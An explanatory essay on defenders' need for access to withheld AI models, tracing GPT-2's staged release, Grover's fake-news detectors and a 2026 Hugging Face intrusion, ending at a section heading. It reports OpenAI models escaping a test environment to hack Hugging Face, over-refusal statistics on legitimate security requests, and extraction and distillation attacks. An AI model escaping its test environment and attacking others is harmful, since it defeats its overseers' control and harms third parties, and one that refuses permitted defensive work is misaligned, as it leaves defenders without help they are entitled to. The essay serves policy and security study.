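# When defending against a model's misuse requires access to the model itself

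## What defenders need from a withheld model

AI developers sometimes withhold a model, or block some of its capabilities, because people could misuse it. Defenders may need the same model to counter that misuse. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's staff submitted the intruder's commands to leading commercial models for analysis. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

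The worry behind this episode is older than 2026 and applies well beyond hacking. It comes down to three premises:

1. The best defence against misuse of a model uses that model or its equal.
2. The developer withholds the model because of that misuse.
3. So withholding weakens the defence as well as the attack.

The conclusion in the last line follows only if someone outside the company has to do the defending. A critic can reject that separate claim while accepting the rest.

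*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) gave early support to the idea that defenders need the model itself. Its fake-news generator, Grover, was also the best detector of Grover's own articles, at 92% accuracy. Defenders don't need the model itself when a substitute, or surrogate model, works as well. Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 as a substitute. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and run it. Running on their own machines, it helped them work through more than 17,000 logged events in hours, where they would usually have needed days. GLM-5.2 was good enough for this job, but Hugging Face published no comparison with the models that had blocked it, so GLM-5.2 may or may not have been as good as those models. One clear advantage was that the attack data, and the credentials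 in it, never left the company.

Attackers may also have an equivalent model already, in which case withholding this one hinders only defenders. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) use the term counterfactual possession for cases where a would-be attacker would get the knowledge without publication, either by working it out or from other attackers. They argue that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. They are wary of the related excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, and want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make.

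In the Hugging Face case, the attacking side had more than an equivalent model. OpenAI later said the intruder was a combination of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability internally, with reduced safeguards, and they escaped from the test environment.

Developers sometimes also keep models secret for reasons other than fear of misuse. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) note in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for not disclosing GPT-4's design. Where the motive is commercial, the second premise is false, but defenders lose the same access.

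The remaining option is for the developer to run the defence itself, so that the model never leaves its computers. It can train its own filters, check suspicious text on request or look for software flaws on other people's behalf. But it may not choose to. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, doubt that companies have the incentive to govern access responsibly when doing so conflicts with their duties to shareholders.

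### How a language model generates text

Several defences depend on how language models generate text. A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A separate step then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The process repeats with the longer text until the draw produces an end marker or the text reaches a maximum length (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*).

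A classroom exercise, USC's *What Could the Model Have Said?* (2026), has students type "The most important thing about education is" into a small model and look at the ten likeliest next words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "that" has a probability of 0.3 and "to" has 0.2, while thousands of other tokens share the remaining half. Over many runs the text would continue with "that" about three times in ten. The probability of a whole text x of N tokens is the product of these steps:

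p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Anyone who can run the model can compute the product for any text, including text the model didn't write, and see where the wording differs from what the model would most likely have produced. Someone chatting with the model through a website normally sees only the sampled tokens.

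Developers can adjust how a model draws each token. They often exclude unlikely tokens before the draw, keeping only the 50 most likely, for example (top-k sampling), or only the most likely tokens that together make up 96% of the probability (top-p, or nucleus, sampling). They can also let a secret number, the watermark key, influence which token is drawn. The text still reads normally, but someone with the key can later measure the pattern this leaves.

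### Four defensive jobs

Detecting outputs means judging whether a text, image, piece of code or biological design came from a particular model. Dathathri and colleagues are not optimistic about detectors that learn to tell human from machine text. These perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds of writing, may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often, and rely on differences that may shrink as models improve. They also need repeated retraining on fresh output from newer models.

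A misuse classifier is a model that blocks requests or answers it classifies as harmful. It learns from examples, including harmful ones, which are hard to produce with a model that refuses to write them.

Refusals also hinder other defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 exchanges from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the three models tested refused 12.2% overall, including 34.3% of requests about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about hardening a system. They refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers reworded the requests to remove the claim of authorisation, refusals on the same tasks fell to 13.7%.

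The models date from 2024, and the count includes vague answers as well as outright refusals, so the exact percentages are probably a poor guide to current systems. The result about authority seems more durable, because attackers can also type "I'm on the blue team", which is some reason to distrust the claim. A real defender's permission has to reach the system some way other than through the prompt.

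Red-teaming means testing a system's safeguards by attacking it with permission, to find weaknesses before others do. Testing a surrogate is little help in finding out whether a particular system's safeguards hold. Ordinary access to the system itself also has limits, because a tester who gets a refusal cannot tell whether the model lacks a dangerous skill or has it but refused to use it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends testing a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

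Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that only asking a model questions and reading its answers is an unreliable way to find jailbreaks (prompts that get round the safeguards) or hidden backdoors, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Most outside evaluators still work this way, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

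The remaining job is to find and fix weaknesses outside the AI system that a model could help someone exploit, such as a flaw in widely used software or a gap in the screening of DNA orders. Defenders use the model much as an attacker would, but before attackers do, which is why defenders got the 2026 hacking models Mythos and GPT-Cyber first.

The value of a head start depends on whether a fix exists. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that programmers can often patch software within weeks, and that the patch spreads by automatic update. By contrast, there is still no vaccine for HIV. They also cite a researcher who showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system, so knowing about the flaw early did not make it cheap to fix.

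### Forms of access

These jobs call for different things from the developer. Roughly from least to most, a defender might get:

| Form of access | What it allows | What it risks if it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Samples (outputs, with no means of running the model) | Training a detector on known outputs | Others can train a model to imitate them |
| A service that the developer runs for the defender | Getting a verdict or a result without touching the model | Attackers can rework their material until it passes |
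| A checking key | Testing any text for a watermark without the model | Holders can edit the watermark away or forge it |
| Queries (sending requests to a model on the developer's computers) | Choosing the inputs, collecting fresh samples, trying to break the safeguards | Whatever misuse the safeguards miss, and imitation on a larger scale |
| Queries with probabilities | Measuring how likely the model finds a text; more precise tests | Clues to the model's size and design |
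| A helpful-only version | Writing harmful examples for a classifier; seeing what the model can really do | Direct help for an attacker |
| Internal activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer) | Finding abilities and weaknesses that queries miss | More material for reverse-engineering the model |
| Weights | Running, studying and retraining the model without the developer | Copies that nobody can recall, with safeguards that anyone can remove |

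The order is only a rough guide. Kembery and colleagues warn that talk of a "spectrum of access" suggests that usefulness rises steadily with access, and the watermark key is a good counterexample. The watermark described by Dathathri and colleagues changes only the random draw of each token, so a defender could not detect it from the weights alone but could detect it with the key, even without the model.

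Access that shows less of a model's inside is not always less dangerous. Charnock and colleagues sort access by how much of the model an outsider can see. Black-box access allows only questions and answers, grey-box access gives a partial view of the inside, and white-box access shows everything. Access to a helpful-only model counts as black-box because the tester only asks it questions, but Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious tester could use the model to help carry out a cyberattack.

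Some of the risks in the table have already materialised. Carlini and colleagues showed how a model's output probabilities can leak information about its size. In its last step, a language model turns an internal list of h numbers into a score for each token in its vocabulary. Because h is much smaller than the number of tokens, the scores can vary in only h independent ways. An outsider who collects the scores for more than h different prompts will find that each new set is a combination of earlier ones. The point where this starts reveals h, which is a rough guide to the model's size.

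The same data yield the last layer of weights, up to a change of coordinates. Commercial interfaces returned only a few probabilities at a time, so the researchers first had to reconstruct the full scores from many queries. For two of OpenAI's smaller models, ada and babbage, the whole attack cost under $20. One layer is not nearly enough to make a working copy, but OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after learning of the attack.

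A model can be imitated without access to its output probabilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, in order to improve their own models. Anthropic thinks such copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It also lists security research programmes among the routes people most often exploit to set up fraudulent accounts, which complicates the case for making such programmes more generous.

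A leak of weights is the hardest to contain, since people can keep passing copies around indefinitely. Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box access" as a way to get most of the benefit without that risk. An outsider can run any analysis on the model, including retraining it, but cannot copy the weights. In 2019 Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead author, was sceptical of a more limited version, in which researchers could do minimal probing of a model without seeing its weights. He argued in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that this would probably either fail to prevent misuse or hamper work on defences. The access Casper and colleagues propose is much closer to full use of the model.

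The length of access matters as well as its depth. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities.

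## GPT-2, 2019: releasing a language model in stages

OpenAI, then a small research lab, announced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but declined to publish it in full. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening line, it could write a page or more of coherent prose, though a good sample usually took a few tries. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the lab's concerns that people could use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. The lab released a model less than a tenth of the size, along with a technical paper and code for generating text, but withheld the training data and training code.

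OpenAI did not expect this to hold for long. It acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the model, and hoped to limit who did so first and give the field time to discuss the implications. It had not yet planned a release in stages either. That policy, of publishing weaker versions first and studying them before publishing stronger ones, came in an update in May. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the episode, give the full sequence:

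| 2019 | Model published | What else outsiders received |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, a simple detector, and access to the larger models for chosen partners |
| August | 774 million | A template for the sharing agreement and a first version of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and the final report |

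(Documents from early 2019 give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. OpenAI later restated them.)

In Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a senior member of OpenAI says that withholding GPT-2 was "a symbolic thing" as well as a response to fears of misuse. Staff wanted the field to practise caution before models became more dangerous. They also felt hurried because Google researchers had just named long, realistic articles as a possible use of a similar system. Such practice could be worthwhile even if GPT-2 itself was fairly harmless, which makes the episode harder to judge.

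### What defenders received

For the first three months, defenders had little beyond the smallest model. Rowan Zellers of the Grover team complained in The Gradient that OpenAI had demonstrated its best model to journalists but given researchers working on defences a "watered-down" one. Matt Gardner, another language researcher, wrote in a Twitter post quoted by The Next Web that no researchers he knew of had seen the large model. OpenAI's Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage said in February that the lab had considered a programme for vetted researchers, VentureBeat reported.

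The dataset that OpenAI published in May was open to anyone. It held about 250,000 texts for each combination of four model sizes and two sampling settings (with and without top-k sampling), or around two million in total. OpenAI added some of the human-written pages that GPT-2 had learned from, since a detector needs examples of both human and generated text.

Releasing a fixed set of the model's output gave propagandists almost nothing, because they could not steer it towards a new subject. But it let anyone train a detector on text from a model that OpenAI would not publish for another six months. Including text from the largest model mattered, because OpenAI found that detectors trained on the smaller models' text did worse on text from the larger ones.

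But the dataset's users couldn't choose the prompts, and the dataset as announced in May left out text generated with nucleus sampling, which OpenAI had most trouble detecting. An attacker could also fine-tune the model (train it further on a narrower set of texts), and no fixed dataset could include output from every possible fine-tuned version.

Studying fine-tuning required access to the model, not just samples of its output. OpenAI partnered with four institutions. Cornell University studied how readily people believe generated disinformation, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied use by extremists, and the University of Oregon studied bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied the question closest to defence, whether detectors still work after fine-tuning. Partners signed a legal agreement to receive the model, used a secure interface for generating text from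 it, or both.

Under the agreement, a partner could use the model only for purposes listed in its own contract and had to report to OpenAI every four weeks. It had to submit any manuscript for safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher, then wait for written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. OpenAI's liability was tightly limited, while the partner's was unlimited. These strict terms were a lot to ask of a university. A security researcher might also balk at the approval clause, since a developer could most easily cite safety to block a finding that its model is dangerous.

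Solaiman and colleagues write that the agreements took "extensive negotiation", but give no figure for the time or legal fees. They thank prospective partners "regardless of whether we ended up partnering", which suggests that some talks did not lead to a partnership. They concluded that no standard agreement would suit everyone, and proposed vetting people once for access to several models, as genomics researchers do with shared data. They also warned that each additional partner makes a leak more likely.

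Zellers had chosen a looser method for the largest Grover model. By July he had given its weights to more than 30 research teams, after checking each applicant's details. He called this time-intensive and disliked that his team had made up the rules alone. Shevlane considers the method very insecure, because the check was largely a Google search for the applicant's name. Neither team had found a way to vet large numbers of people well.

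### What the partners found

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain tested how credible readers found news stories from three of the models. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, all from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements, but nobody picked out the best stories. For each model, 200 people hired online read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the three ratings into a score out of 10.

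The 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the two smaller models was statistically significant. The difference between the two larger ones was not, though Kreps and McCain expected that it would be with more respondents. The full model's advantage showed mainly in its best stories. Of its 200 readers, 19 gave top marks on all three counts, compared with 14 for the 774-million model. Some readers suspected "fake news" in their written comments, but none suggested that a machine had written the story.

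This is decent evidence about one reader and one story, but much weaker evidence about flooding a forum with comments, where volume may matter more than writing quality.

Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: manifestos by white supremacist attackers, speeches by the leader of Islamic State, anarchist texts, and Marxist-Leninist texts. They prompted each model with the words "The greatest danger facing the world today is", fed the last sentence of its output back in three times, and joined the pieces. They collected about 50 such texts per model.

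The models picked up the vocabulary of their sources, and a clustering program could separate the texts by ideology. The models made some mistakes, such as a far-right text that attacked Christianity for several lines, apparently because its source manifesto repeats such attacks to rebut them. In a small test, fine-tuning made the text much harder for Grover's public detector to catch. But that detector almost never flagged human writing, so the Middlebury team thought even one or two flags per hundred texts from the same account would be reasonable grounds for suspicion.

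Neither the public dataset nor an interface that only generated text would have allowed this experiment. It is less clear whether the experiment needed one of the withheld models, because the Middlebury write-up does not give the size of the model used. Solaiman and colleagues note that Adelani and colleagues had fine-tuned the public 124-million-parameter model to write fake product reviews that people found convincing. OpenAI's final report contains no results from the Texas project on detection.

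### The decision to publish the full model

OpenAI wrote in November that the Cornell scores made it more inclined to release the full model, because the gain in credibility over the 774-million-parameter model seemed low. The gain was only 0.19 points, partly because the comparison was with a model OpenAI had already published in August. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million-parameter model, the largest OpenAI had published before then.

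Nobody could take back the August model, so 0.19 was the right figure for the November decision. But each stage of a release moves the baseline, so steps that look small individually can add up. The August release was the bigger step by this measure. In the same post that released that 774-million-parameter model, OpenAI wrote that early results on how convincing people found generated text made it "generally more cautious".

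The lab also reported "no strong evidence of misuse". Its staff had watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They saw some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code and no actual cases. The people discussing it showed little technical skill, and interest had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues concede that such monitoring could easily miss state-backed groups, and mention that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The monitoring also covered only the publicly available models, so it was at best indirect evidence about the one OpenAI was still withholding.

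By November OpenAI had also adopted its critics' argument, writing that it was publishing the full weights "to facilitate detection of outputs of GPT-2 models". Other groups had released larger models since August, but OpenAI kept to its schedule, partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

### Objections and replicas

Zellers also told Shevlane that not releasing the model was "the biggest danger", because defenders who could not study such models would be unable to respond when adversaries built better ones. VentureBeat reported a live discussion with OpenAI researchers in which Anima Anandkumar, then head of machine-learning research at Nvidia, said that withholding the model hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious groups from copying it.

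OpenAI replied to Zellers that releasing models for defence has benefits but also enables misuse, and that "defenses are not impenetrable". It also had evidence against his premise, since its best detector of GPT-2 text used a different model, RoBERTa. Training that detector required GPT-2's outputs but not its weights. This suggests that the May dataset was close to what people building detectors needed, and that the stronger reason to release the weights was to study what attackers might do with them.

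Hugh Zhang's essay in The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, questions whether the public needed protecting at all. He distinguishes destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones. Society's only defense against the first kind is to restrict them, he argues, but deception loses most of its power once people know about it. He says Stalin's doctored photographs worked because the public trusted photographs, while Photoshop has done little damage because everyone has heard of it. Zhang would accept a short delay if OpenAI committed to a release date.

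Eric Zelikman replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* that the comparison does not hold for text, because people can learn to distrust photographs but tell each other almost everything in words. He worried most about astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support, which GPT-2 could do by producing endless short, varied comments. The remedies he could think of, such as verifying every user's identity, would ruin much of what people value in open forums. Zelikman favoured giving non-profit researchers access under contract, roughly what OpenAI began offering in May, and expected a replica to appear online within months anyway.

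The two agreed that secrecy would be temporary but disagreed about whether public suspicion could substitute for a detector. The Cornell work supports Zelikman's view, at least for 2019, because readers who noticed errors in the stories often explained them away.

Replicas appeared about when he expected. In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that he had trained his own version. It had taken him about 200 hours of work, on computers that Google lent him for free. He planned to publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He emailed OpenAI and was talking to its policy director, Jack Clark, by the next day. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of advanced AI, then argued to him that holding back his model would set a useful norm for more dangerous systems later.

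Leahy did not release the model. With OpenAI's help, he also found that it was far weaker than he had thought, as he explained in an *Addendum*. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the next word in long passages, it scored 109 and GPT-2 scored 8.6 (lower is better). He doubted it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, though he believed its faults were easy to fix.

Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, came much closer to replicating GPT-2. In August, they and their colleagues published a 1.5-billion-parameter replica, described in *OpenGPT-2*, that performed about as well as the original on most of their tests. They estimated that it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided. Neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted Grover's published code, so code released for defence helped them build an open copy of the model OpenAI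 was withholding.

They also presented their release as a defensive measure, arguing that large language models were the best tool against generated text. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Vanya Cohen argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Clark answered in the same article that the field would one day need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

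Communication between OpenAI and the groups replicating GPT-2 was poor. The Brown team tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers and failed, while Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI usually could not find out how far replication efforts had progressed, though by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. People were still downloading the Brown students' substitute for OpenAI's unpublished training data nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

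### What the delay gained

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious actor could download a model similar to the full GPT-2. The delay would have held back people who could run such a model but not train one, the group that Shevlane and Dafoe think publication helps most. A government could have spent $50,000 to train its own model instead of waiting.

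Defenders could have gained more from those months. Shevlane finds that where access for researchers conflicted with limiting the model's spread, OpenAI chose to limit the spread. That choice is defensible for the weights, but it doesn't explain the timing of the dataset. It is hard to see what risk those texts would have posed in February but not in May. Much of the outside work on detection came from groups that could build their own generators, such as Zellers's team and Facebook's AI researchers, which supports Anandkumar's worry about groups that couldn't.

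The staged release was more successful as a precedent. Hugging Face held back its own large version of GPT-2, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator. A writer for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, credited OpenAI's delay with starting the most attention-grabbing AI governance discussion of 2019.

Nobody can say how much misuse the delay prevented, or whether giving more researchers earlier access would have produced better detectors. OpenAI found no misuse of the smaller models, which is equally consistent with the delay being well judged or unnecessary. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Clark looking back on the decision and comparing it to a trader being right about what will happen but wrong about when. Willison adds that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch for about $20.

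## Grover, 2019: detecting fake news with the model that wrote it

Rowan Zellers based his complaint that OpenAI had left defenders without the model they needed on an experiment in which Grover was the best detector of its own fake news articles. Zellers and his colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI concluded from this result that developers should release strong generators. Later that year, OpenAI published its own detection experiments on GPT-2, and the results mostly count against that argument.

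### The experiment

Grover has the same architecture as GPT-2 and comes in three sizes: Base (124 million parameters), Large (355 million) and Mega (1.5 billion). The team trained it only on news, using 120 gigabytes of articles published by 5,000 sites from December 2016 to March 2019. Grover treats an article as a set of fields (website, date, authors, headline and body) and can write any of them from the others. Given the headline "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism" and the name of a newspaper, it writes a body to match. That makes it easier to steer than GPT-2, which only continues the text it is given.

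Crowdworkers rated, on a scale of 1 to 3, how much each article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so the scores mostly reflect style. Propaganda by human writers averaged 2.19, and Grover's versions of the same pieces averaged 2.42. Grover could give propaganda the tone of a newspaper, but the test did not measure whether the articles changed anyone's mind.

The detection test simulated the situation of a social media platform, which has plenty of real news but few fakes by any one propagandist, mainly those saved from accounts it has blocked. So the team trained each detector on 5,000 Grover articles and 5,000 human ones, then tested it on 8,000 more. The training articles were all based on news from April 2019, which Grover had not seen in its own training.

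To turn Grover into a detector, the team put a marker at the end of each article and trained an added layer to classify the article as "human" or "machine" from the list of numbers the model computes at that marker. They started from a copy of Grover saved after 700,000 training steps, while the generator came from the same training run after 800,000 steps. The main result therefore applies to a defender who has nearly the same model as the adversary, though with different weights.

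The table gives each detector's accuracy at classifying articles one at a time. Guessing would score 50%. For each pairing, the team tried several nucleus sampling settings and reported the result for the one that was hardest for that detector.

| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy on text from the 1.5-billion generator | Accuracy on text from the 355-million generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega | 1.5 billion | 92.0% | 98.5% |
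| Grover-Large | 355 million | 80.8% | 91.2% |
| BERT-Large | 340 million | 73.1% | 75.9% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% | 78.0% |
| Grover-Base | 124 million | 70.1% | 80.0% |
| BERT-Base | 110 million | 67.2% | 76.6% |

BERT is a Google model that learns by filling in blanks in a text, using the words on both sides. It was the best detector available other than Grover, so the paper compares Grover-Mega's 92% with BERT-Large's 73%. But Grover-Mega is more than four times the size of BERT-Large. At equal size, Grover scores 80.8% and BERT 73.1%, so only about 8 points of the 19-point lead are left, and the other 11 come from using a bigger model. At the smallest size, Grover leads by 3 points. The paper did not test a BERT with 1.5 billion parameters, so we don't know how much of the gap a larger BERT would have closed.

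A close match between detector and generator still seems to help. Grover-Large led BERT-Large by 15 points on text from the generator of its own size, about twice its lead on text from the larger generator.

The GPT-2 result counts against the broader claim that generators make the best detectors. GPT-2 is a generator with the same architecture as Grover, yet it was worse than BERT-Large at detecting the largest model's text. GPT-2 had learned from general web pages, while the Grover team had adapted BERT to news, so similar training data may matter as much as being a generator. Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2020) also point out in *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* that the team never tested whether BERT is the best detector of text that BERT writes.

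### Why the generator has an advantage

During training, a language model predicts the next token of text that a person wrote, but when it generates, it continues its own output. One odd word makes that output slightly unlike the training data, which makes the next prediction a little worse, and the text gradually drifts away from human writing. Researchers call this exposure bias. Zellers and colleagues measured the drift with perplexity, a score for how improbable a text is according to a model. Articles that Grover-Mega wrote by sampling freely had higher perplexity than human articles, and the gap widened as the articles went on.

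Nucleus sampling limits the drift by cutting off the tail, the many tokens to which the model assigns low probability. This improves the text but leaves its own trace, because human writers occasionally use words from the tail.

Take a setting of 0.96, which keeps the top 96% of the probability. If the model's probabilities describe human writing well, each human token has about a 96% chance of falling inside the permitted set. The chance that a human article of n tokens never leaves it is then

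0.96ⁿ

which is about 1.7% for 100 tokens and roughly one in 700 million for 500. An article from the generator never leaves the set at all. In principle, then, a detector only has to look for the occasional unlikely word. If a long article has none, a machine probably wrote it.

To do this, the detector has to know where the cut fell at each word, which depends on the generator's probabilities. A detector with nearly the same probabilities can place the cut accurately, but one with different probabilities will misplace it, so that some of the generator's permitted words seem to lie in the tail, making the pattern less clear. The team suggests that this is why BERT did worse.

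The propagandist therefore does best with a setting in between, because sampling too freely brings back the drift and cutting too much makes the missing tail obvious. Detection was hardest at settings between about 0.92 and 0.98, depending on the detector. The hardest setting for BERT-Large was considerably lower than for Grover-Large, which fits the idea that BERT has trouble locating the cut. This evidence is indirect, and the team offers the explanation as a hypothesis, since a trained detector could be relying on something else.

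### The case for releasing Grover

In The Gradient, Zellers gave his reasons for releasing Grover. He thought the model could do little damage because propaganda has to stay closely on message, and getting that from Grover would still take a lot of human work. He also thought withholding it would achieve little. Collecting the data had cost about $10,000 and training the largest model about $25,000, which a serious adversary could afford, and such an adversary would probably train something bigger.

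His argument for release came from threat modeling in computer security, where researchers work out, and often build, the attacks an adversary might use so that they can design defences against them. He argued that the strongest available generator was the best stand-in for a future adversary, and that researchers would need its weights to try new sampling methods or subjects. The Grover team therefore released the model to more than 30 vetted teams. In September 2019 it dropped the application form and let anyone download the largest model, reasoning that other large language models were public by then.

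The cost argument is in some tension with the detection result. If a propagandist trains a new and larger model to write fake articles, defenders would need to know how accurately Grover detects text from a related model whose output they have hardly seen, rather than how accurately it detects its own.

Zellers and colleagues tested a similar case, in which the defender had a weaker Grover model to generate training articles but only a few articles from Grover-Mega, and did not know Grover-Mega's sampling setting. When the defender trained on those few articles alone, accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing. Accuracy rose to about 78% when the defender had between 16 and 256 Grover-Mega articles and used the weaker model to produce the rest of the 5,000 generated articles. It approached 92% only when most of the training set came from Grover-Mega.

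So a smaller model from the same family as the adversary's is very useful when samples are scarce. This is a decent argument for publishing some generators, though the detector's training examples here came from the smaller Grover, and the team had released its smaller models openly from the start.

Results on unrelated generators are mixed. Zellers reported that Grover detected news articles by GPT-2 with 96% accuracy without training on GPT-2's text. But Jawahar and colleagues cite later work by Uchendu and others in which the off-the-shelf Grover detector did poorly on text from other generators. The Middlebury team had already found it much weaker on fine-tuned GPT-2. The project's web page, *Grover* (2019), warned that performance might degrade in practice.

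### OpenAI's detector

In November 2019, OpenAI published a detector based on RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT. RoBERTa isn't built to generate text, and its architecture and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) differ from GPT-2's, so it had no access to GPT-2's probabilities. If Grover's advantage came from sharing the generator's probabilities, RoBERTa should have been at a disadvantage.

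The RoBERTa detector reached about 95% accuracy on text from the full GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 models to detect GPT-2 text, and RoBERTa consistently beat those of equal size. They call this "in part contrary" to the Grover result, and suggest that a model that reads in both directions may be better at detection even if it is less useful for writing.

Clark, Radford and Wu's notes on OpenAI's first detectors describe an earlier test that used only the generator's probabilities. They used GPT-2 to compute the total probability of each text and set a threshold, with no further training. On top-k samples, which are the easy case, this method identified GPT-2's text 81.8% of the time. A simple classifier that only counted words and pairs of words scored 92.7% on the full model's top-k text. The test is not quite a fair one for the missing-tail theory, because a single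 total hides where the unlikely words fall. But the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could download from February, did as well on the full model's top-k text as the full model did, so access to the withheld weights did not improve this crude method.

The two teams' results may be compatible, because starting from the generator may mainly reduce the number of examples a detector needs. The Grover team's detectors had 5,000 generated articles to learn from, while OpenAI could produce as many samples as it liked and published hundreds of thousands. Jawahar and colleagues found that RoBERTa needed about 50,000 generated examples, and as many human ones, to reach 90% on product reviews from a fine-tuned GPT-2 that used nucleus sampling. Reviews are shorter than news articles and harder to classify, so the figures are not directly comparable with Grover's. This explanation is a guess, but if it is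 right, Zellers's claim should be narrowed to say that the weights help most when samples are scarce. A developer that is withholding a model can end that scarcity by publishing more samples.

### Which samples a detector needs

OpenAI also trained RoBERTa on one version of GPT-2 at a time and tested it on the others. When all the text was generated with nucleus sampling, a detector trained on the smallest model's text scored 99.3% on that model but 79.3% on the full one. A detector trained on the full model's text scored 96.0% on the full model. Outsiders had only the smallest model for the first three months, so OpenAI's dataset of samples from the larger ones let someone building this kind of detector score about 17 points higher on the full model.

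A detector trained on text from the 774-million-parameter model scored 95.7% on text from the full 1.5-billion model, only 0.3 points below one trained on the full model's own text. Anyone could download the 774-million model from August. From then on, a defender who could run it had almost no need for the 1.5-billion model, or even samples of its output, to train a detector. Both models came from the same family and the same training data, so a rival company's model of similar size might be a much poorer substitute.

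The sampling method made an even bigger difference. A detector trained on top-k text from the full model scored 99.1% on other top-k text from that model, but only 73.3% on its nucleus-sampled text and 50.2%, about chance, on its freely sampled text. A detector trained on nucleus samples did much better, losing little accuracy on text from the other methods.

This suggests that the omission of nucleus samples from the May dataset was a more serious problem than it might have seemed, although OpenAI later added them. A defender who can query the model and choose the sampling settings doesn't have to rely on the developer to release samples made with the right settings.

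The same approach worked on GPT-3, whose weights stayed private and which OpenAI offered only as a paid service. In *Threat Scenarios and Best Practices for Neural Fake News Detection*, Pagnoni, Garciarena and Tsvetkov (2022) collected 50,000 GPT-3 texts and trained a detector that reached 92.8%. That was only about three points below the 95.9% reached for the largest GPT-2, although GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, is more than a hundred times larger. At the price they quote, $0.06 per thousand tokens, 50,000 texts of 500 tokens each would cost about $1,500.

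That is good evidence that building a detector for a withheld model requires samples of its output but not access to its weights. The conclusion depends on the propagandist using the model unmodified, at settings the defender's samples cover.

### Fine-tuned generators

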